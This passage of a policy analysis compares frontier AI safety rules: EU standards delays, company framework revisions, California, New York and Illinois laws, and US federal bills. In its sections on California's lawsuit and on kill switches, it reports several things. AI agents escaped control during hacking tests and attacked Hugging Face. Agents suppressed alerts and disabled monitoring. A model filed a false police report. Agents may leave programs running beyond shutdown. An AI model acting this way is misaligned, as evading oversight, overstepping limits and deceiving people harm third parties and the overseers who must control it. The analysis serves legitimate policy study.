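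Suppose a program detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the program still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the company wanted the program to detect tumours as well, it would have to return to the agency.

A frontier developer could use a similar plan for routine updates. The plan might allow weekly changes to a model's weights as long as its refusal rate stayed above a minimum and its scores on tests of dangerous skills rose by no more than a set margin. The regulator could then concentrate on larger changes. But a program for reading scans does a single task that can be tested well, while a new frontier model may gain abilities that nobody listed in the plan. The approval should therefore lapse if an update produces an unexpected dangerous ability. The regulator, not the developer, should decide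 what counts as a major change, because a developer may present a major change as a minor one, as Boeing did when it treated MCAS as an addition to an old system.

### The EU's late standards

Legislators can also leave technical detail to a standards body. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and relies on "harmonised standards" to explain how to meet them. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them has to work out for itself what the law requires and persuade the authorities that it is right.

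European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline. The others are still in development.

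Slides on the Council of the EU's website give several reasons. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, many of the experts had never drafted a standard, and reaching consensus took time. In April 2025, the bodies told Euronews (2025) that they were already taking "extraordinary measures" to speed up the work.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced further steps. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also skip the final formal vote if the public consultation went well, and save any comments for the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around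 development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are made.

The European Union postponed the duties on high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Duties for systems such as job screening moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The postponement rewarded companies that had waited over those that had spent money early to prepare for August.

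The last of these duties will apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels has only given itself more time. The extra time may still be useful if the standards are ready by the new dates, which isn't guaranteed.

CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission originally proposed starting the duties six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with fixed final dates in case they never were. This would have given companies time to use the guidance. But companies help write the standards, and some would have had a reason to work slowly. The final law kept only the fixed dates.

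A drafter who relies on outside standards should arrange a substitute in advance, in case the standards are late. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, describes one that several EU laws already use. If harmonised standards are late, the European Commission can issue its own specifications, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The Commission would need enough experts to write them, and companies would have less influence over the result.

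These delays mostly affect systems built for particular uses. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them.

### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues propose a way to regulate before anyone knows enough to write good detailed rules. For each safety practice, a policymaker decides the maximum level of detail the requirement should have and who should specify it. The legislature might set a principle and leave the detail to a regulator, a standards body or the developer. They apply this approach to nine practices, including evaluations, securing model weights and monitoring misuse, and the answer can differ for each.

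"From Principles to Rules" recommends that policymakers start mainly with high-level principles, have regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. The requirements should become more specific over time, though some could be specific from the start.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
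- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more detailed approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong. Most of them look sound for frontier AI in 2026. The weakest is probably the assumption that regulators are better at judging practices than at writing rules, because American meat inspectors struggled to judge companies' plans and a simple ban can be easier to enforce.

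Close oversight also depends on funding. If a legislature passes principles but never funds experts to oversee compliance, developers will interpret the principles for themselves. A general duty to be "safe and secure" would then do little until after an accident.

The other risk is that the detailed rules are never written. Toner and Fist suggest first requiring developers to report the assessments they run, then turning these into specific requirements over time. The law could set a date for that step. For example, each January the regulator might have to publish a list of the safeguards that all the leading developers already use. It would then have six months to make each one mandatory or explain publicly why not. This would turn proven practices into minimum requirements without asking officials to invent them. But it would also give developers a reason not to adopt costly safeguards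 that might become compulsory, so the regulator should be able to add safeguards that only one company uses.

### Plans that companies loosen

A company can change a flexible plan in days, which solves the problem of rules going out of date but also lets the company weaken its commitments just as quickly. Several leading developers revised their voluntary safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026.

In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, because such a release would change the overall level of risk. It promised to confirm that the change was real, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It also removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked dangers and said it would handle that risk through its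 other policies.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. It made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the firm, unilateral commitment to stop training or withhold a model if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful competitors continued, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. The new version added regular public risk reports and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

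Some revisions made frameworks stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. Frameworks also need to change when a safeguard stops working, so a law that prevented companies from revising them would create the same problem as outdated prescriptive rules.

The companies' argument about competition is partly convincing. A developer that stops alone takes all the losses, and the public may gain little if a rival releases a similar model a month later. But this supports a law that binds every developer, rather than letting each developer decide when its promises still apply. A national law would remove the excuse that a domestic competitor has lower standards, though foreign competitors would remain a problem.

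A drafter can make a framework easier to tighten than to loosen. A company could add safeguards immediately, but it would have to give the regulator 60 days' notice and evidence before removing one, and the regulator could refuse. The version of the framework in force when the company starts testing a model should apply to that model until its release, so that a bad result can't lead to a lower standard. Companies might hesitate to try new safeguards that they couldn't easily drop, so the law could let them label a safeguard as a trial and withdraw it within six months if they published what they learned.

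## Frontier AI laws in force

Until recently, a company could loosen its safety framework without breaking any law. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

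| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| **Enforcer** | European Commission | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Attorney general |
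| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **In effect** | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |

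### The European Union

The AI Act sets basic duties for every developer of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. It adds stricter duties for models with systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is capable enough.

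Article 55 sets out the stricter duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These rules take up less than a page of the Act. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

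The safety chapter requires a developer to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer writes down in advance its criteria for an acceptable risk. It then tests the model, compares the results with those criteria and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. By the time it releases the model, it must normally send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its decision. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

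The Code therefore specifies what happens when a company finds no adequate safeguard, which many management-based rules do not. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A cautious developer and a reckless one could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions, and the AI Office would have to show that the reckless developer's criteria were unreasonable.

The deadlines for reporting incidents leave much less to judgment. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

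The Commission has stronger powers than any of the American enforcers. It can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. For a developer with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The Act delayed the power to fine until August 2026, and gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on sale in August 2025 into compliance.

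### California

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

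A large developer must publish a framework describing how it will assess and reduce these risks. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and its response to incidents. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

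The law requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as write them, which gives the frameworks legal force. But according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. They only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer can set very high capability thresholds, promise few safeguards and still comply, provided it describes them honestly. The law forbids releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests only if the developer's framework forbids it.

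The other duties are easier to check. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees whose work involves managing these risks if they report serious dangers.

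### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was close to a general duty. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced most of the text with requirements like California's.

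MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits, and lowered the fines. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents; California usually allows 15 days.

New York's most important addition is probably a regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law and be partly funded by fees on large developers. The department can write further rules without going back to the legislature. If companies' frameworks proved too vague, the office might be able to specify what they must contain, whereas California would probably need to amend its law.

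Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026. It is the first of the state laws to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the developer hires the auditor, an arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. The auditor also checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so a company could get a good audit by following a weak framework.

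The Illinois law's framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That is 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed the law. If METR's latest trend continues, models will be able to take on tasks about 19 times as long by the end of that period. The state disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027.

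### Sorting the duties

The main duties in these laws fall into three of the four forms:

| Duty | Where it appears | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's worst risks and decide how to reduce them | All four laws | Management-based |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The three states | Management-based |
| Report an incident by a fixed deadline | California, New York and the EU's Code | Prescriptive |
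| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | California | Prescriptive |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Prescriptive, though the audit supports a management-based duty |
| Keep the model adequately secure | EU | Performance standard, but a vague one |

No law in the table sets a pass mark for a dangerous capability or for how well a model refuses harmful requests. The EU comes closest to a performance standard with its security requirements. Signatories to its Code must aim to protect their models against insiders and non-government attackers, and they can replace the measures it lists with others that achieve the same goal. But the Code doesn't specify a test for whether they have succeeded.

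The drafters were sensible to leave out pass marks for catastrophic capabilities, since nobody has a reliable test for them. They had less reason to leave them out for things a regulator could measure now, such as how quickly a developer can shut down every running copy of a model. None of these laws requires a company with a detailed emergency shutdown plan to prove that the plan works.

### What the laws have produced

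The clearest result of these laws is that developers are now legally required to publish frameworks. Anthropic published one for California in December 2025 and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate. SB 53 binds a company to the framework it publishes under the law. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's firm commitment to stop training, which did not necessarily change what the state could enforce.

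Less is publicly known about incident reporting, because California keeps individual reports confidential and its Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first annual summary until 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have submitted, if any.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model acting against the company's wishes once its cybersecurity skills reached a "high" level. OpenAI treated the model as having reached that level but did not apply those safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguously worded and that the company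 had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

OpenAI may well have meant that. But a company that benefits from ambiguity in its own framework has little reason to write clearly. A statute could let the regulator decide what an unclear commitment means, or require the company to follow the stricter reading until it publishes a correction.

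### Trust but verify

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law, is the fullest defence of this approach so far. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the guide, and Scott Singer led the writing.

Singer and colleagues argue that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act before they understand a risk, but that the harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence. The law leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose how well these work, because companies have most of the expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

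Others doubt that SB 53 does much to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter AI regulation, but its prediction has held up quite well. A watchdog raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI learned from Hugging Face about the break-in there.

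The two views differ less than they seem to, because Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and name several gaps. They write that California needs more people and organisations that can evaluate models, that the government needs enough information about serious incidents, and that the state has to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building more capable AI. They also list choices the state should make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

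The last of these matters especially to an emergency office with few AI specialists. If developers report every odd result, a serious warning could go unread, but a narrow definition would exclude the near misses that are most useful for preventing a disaster.

Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, works at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they don't discredit the report.

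California has begun to fill the first gap. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two new laws. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

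On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months at the time of the attack, so the case is a useful test of which laws a state uses when something goes wrong.

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two laws on its title page. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law mentions AI, and the title page does not cite SB 53.

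Both laws impose general duties. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta described the principle as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". A court would have to decide, months after the attack, which safeguards were proper for testing hundreds of hacking agents.

A violation of SB 53 could still indirectly help the state prove its case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a practice as unlawful if it breaks another law. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public by promising strict control and constant monitoring of its tests. This resembles a complaint that a company ignored its own plan. Companies' written safety plans are therefore useful evidence even when the legal claim rests on a general duty.

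#### Why SB 53 may not have been enough

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face accessed five customer datasets but is not known to have injured anyone, so it may not meet the definition.

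Another category that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but the agents were in a test of hacking skills, so OpenAI might not be able to rely on the exemption. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This looks closer to the definition, although lawyers could still argue over whether the agents used deception and how much the risk had increased.

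Another weakness of the reporting deadline is that it runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. The state says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A developer that monitors its agents badly will discover and report fewer incidents, so a deadline needs to come with a duty to look for them.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Many of the others may not have met SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, in which case OpenAI could legally have left them out of its reports to the state.

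The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An official with a right to inspect OpenAI's systems and logs would not have had to rely on what the company chose to send.

#### The money and the remedies

The total penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends on how the court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could instead count each customer who was misled as a violation, in which case the total for a million customers would be $5 billion.

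This large range makes it hard for a company to estimate in advance what a violation would cost. The state's other requests may matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders to end the practices. A judge could order specific precautions, such as keeping hacking tests off the internet, which would amount to a prescriptive rule for one company.

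#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. The company says it is isolating its tests more thoroughly, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring.

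OpenAI is right that the problem is wider. Earlier in November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their suit, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also cites incidents involving other companies, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a widespread problem could equally mean that all these companies have inadequate safeguards.

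Both cases are before the San Francisco Superior Court, which has not yet decided whether the companies broke the law. Suing is also harder for private groups than for the state, because the groups must show that they lost money or property. If Bonta wins, developers will learn more from the judgment about what the general duty requires. SB 53 will still apply if he loses, but the state will have learned that its older laws don't fill the gaps.

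Two days after Bonta sued, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a much stricter law. A state agency had prepared them with four outside experts, including Hadfield. Under the recommendations, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of recursive self-improvement. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law and decide which baseline standards should require specific precautions and which should require specific results.

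## US federal proposals compared

Several proposals in Congress resemble the stricter law recommended to California's governor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, count three serious frontier AI bills:

- The FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the July version, H.R. 9925. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-led it, put out a revised version in November without him.
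- The SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a narrower AI Kill Switch Act.

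None of these is close to becoming law. Trahan has announced a summary of her revised bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service, 19 November). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors released on 2 December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control.

| | Main form | Who tests | What can stop a model | State law |
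|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised) | Management-based | Independent verifiers | A government order | Keeps stronger laws |
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Depends on the standards officials write | Government evaluators inside the company | Failing the standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Keeps stronger laws |
| **MONITOR Act** | Depends on the conditions for approval | Independent verifiers | Lack of approval | Keeps stronger laws |
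| **Anthropic's draft** | Mainly a duty to undergo outside evaluation | Registered private evaluators | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some laws |

The AI Kill Switch Act is a performance standard for one safeguard, so it could sit alongside any of the others.

### Who writes the standard

The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, but the July version would still control some of what companies do. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework covering its risk thresholds, the security of its weights, and its decisions about release and internal use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. This is a management-based rule like California's, but with a regulator who could reject a plan that lacks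 substance.

The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier to judge whether their precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. The July bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the risk would be acceptable. A more useful model could carry more risk, even if the people exposed to the danger got few of the benefits. The verifier would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

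The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government, but it leaves open what type of standards these would be. Officials could write a prescriptive rule requiring isolated networks for hacking tests, a performance-based rule setting a minimum refusal rate, or a management-based rule requiring a better risk assessment. A government pass mark for biological weapons risk would be no more reliable than one chosen by a company, because both would rely on the same test.

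The draft's most unusual power is to limit the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on compute would be prescriptive and fairly easy to check, but developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. A limit on capability growth would be a performance standard and would avoid this problem, but only if someone can measure the growth. METR's time-horizon test is already unreliable for the strongest models. The draft also refers to companies "specifying" the bounds, so a company might propose its own number for the center to review. That would be closer to a management-based rule.

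Many safety groups want the government to write the standards. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, posted by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories make three main demands: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They argue that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders can't tell whether developers keep their own commitments. The SAFE AI Act would meet all three demands, and the revised FRONTIER Act would meet the last two.

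Sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act preferred to have companies write plans and outsiders check them. Rep. Obernolte's office argued that applying the duties only to companies with large AI research budgets avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" and spares smaller companies needless paperwork. As with California's law, officials could learn from the plans before setting specific requirements. But as with Illinois's audits, a company might pass the checks by following a weak plan.

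Some groups support both approaches. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, signed the September letter, and Trahan welcomed its support for the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A group can reasonably want verified plans now and binding standards later, once it is clear what works.

### Who tests

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are deployed internally or externally. The center that tests models today would need many more staff to do this.

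The other two bills rely on independent organisations. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers. Under the Act's July version, the Under Secretary would license verifiers, who could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they remained independent of the industry. But each developer would hire its own verifier, which could repeat the problem with auditors in Gujarat. Schiff had called for monitors inside the companies before he introduced the MONITOR Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote that they must be "truly independent" and that the law should require them at every company.

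Anthropic's draft has lighter requirements for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). That would stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but not from rehiring a lenient evaluator.

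For now, the only national arrangement is voluntary. Six companies reached an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December the administration's SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for them to hire outside safety auditors. Signing a contract is enough to meet that deadline. The coalition's signatories welcomed the companies' recent voluntary commitments but said those commitments cover only what the companies allow.

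### What stops a model

The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set nearly the same threshold for blocking a model: an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to about 50 people. In both, an evaluator that finds such a risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The proposals differ mainly in what happens after the department is told.

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without first having to justify the decision. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, according to The Next Web, the government would first have to prove the risk to a court, and the developer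 could presumably keep using the model in the meantime.

There is a reasonable case for a high bar, because a mistaken order could cost a developer a great deal and cut off its customers, and officials might use a looser power against a company they disliked. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's proposals "sensible policies". But evidence about catastrophic risks is rarely clear, and a model can be very dangerous even when no one can show that the danger is imminent.

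In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to block a model than it is now. The Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, which calls this an awkward use of that law. However, the July FRONTIER Act may also make blocking a model harder, because it made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An export order on other grounds might survive, but a court would have to decide which grounds counted as separate.

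The attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen below both thresholds, which are close to California's, so officials would have had to argue about what the agents might do next. The July bill would still have made the attack easier to learn about, because its definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control, apparently without California's condition that someone die or be injured.

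Under the July bill, a company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. If its model earned $20 million a day, paying a single daily fine would be cheaper than obeying. Willful violations would also be a crime, which would probably deter executives more than the fines.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to guarantee that they can shut a system down, without dictating the mechanism. Without that ability, a developer couldn't carry out an order to stop. A regulator could test the ability with a surprise drill. Rep. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported the requirement.

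The drafter would still have to define "shut down", because an agent may have started programs on other companies' machines, and stopping the original model would not necessarily stop those programs. Even a switch that works within minutes does not help until someone notices the problem.

### Licensing and open-weight models

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

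Licensing and emergency orders would often lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When it is unclear, a model goes ahead under an emergency-order system but waits under a licensing system. Evaluations for biological weapons seldom give clear evidence, so this default could decide many cases. Licensing can also use any form of rule, because approval could depend on passing a test, installing particular safeguards or having a convincing plan.

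A licence for release would not cover accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal deployment would not necessarily prevent them either, so both laws would need separate precautions for evaluations.

Critics fear that licensing would end open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A regulator might require the developer to monitor misuse and be able to withdraw the model, but nobody can do either reliably once the weights are public. Officials might also refuse licenses too often, since people would blame them for a disaster but would hardly notice the research they had prevented. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American licensing law wouldn't remove the copies already online but could leave American researchers more dependent on them.

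But nobody can recall published weights, which is also a reason to check them before release. Licensing only frontier models would exempt most open models, since the best ones are some months behind. How many would need a license depends heavily on the threshold and on how often officials update it.

As a compromise, regulators could judge a new model by what it adds to those already available. The July FRONTIER Act does something similar for weapons, counting only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". A model no better than one people can already download would then be fairly easy to approve. But each release could justify the next, and a single careless foreign developer could lower the standard for everyone. A licensing law should also give officials a deadline, because an application could otherwise wait for years, as Toyota's petition on headlights did.

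Even without licensing, a performance standard could effectively ban open-weight models. No open-weight developer could comply with a kill-switch requirement that covered copies on other people's computers.

### When the duties begin and how they change

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, when models could be far more capable. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. The government needs some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but duties to report incidents and admit inspectors need much less preparation and could begin sooner.

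The July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules: minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and what counts as a major change to a model or framework. That is ambitious for a new office, given how long American agencies usually take to write rules.

The July bill set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary could raise it to keep pace with frontier models, but the bill's summary mentions no power to lower it if models with dangerous abilities could later be trained with less compute. The bill also counted spending across affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries.

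### State law

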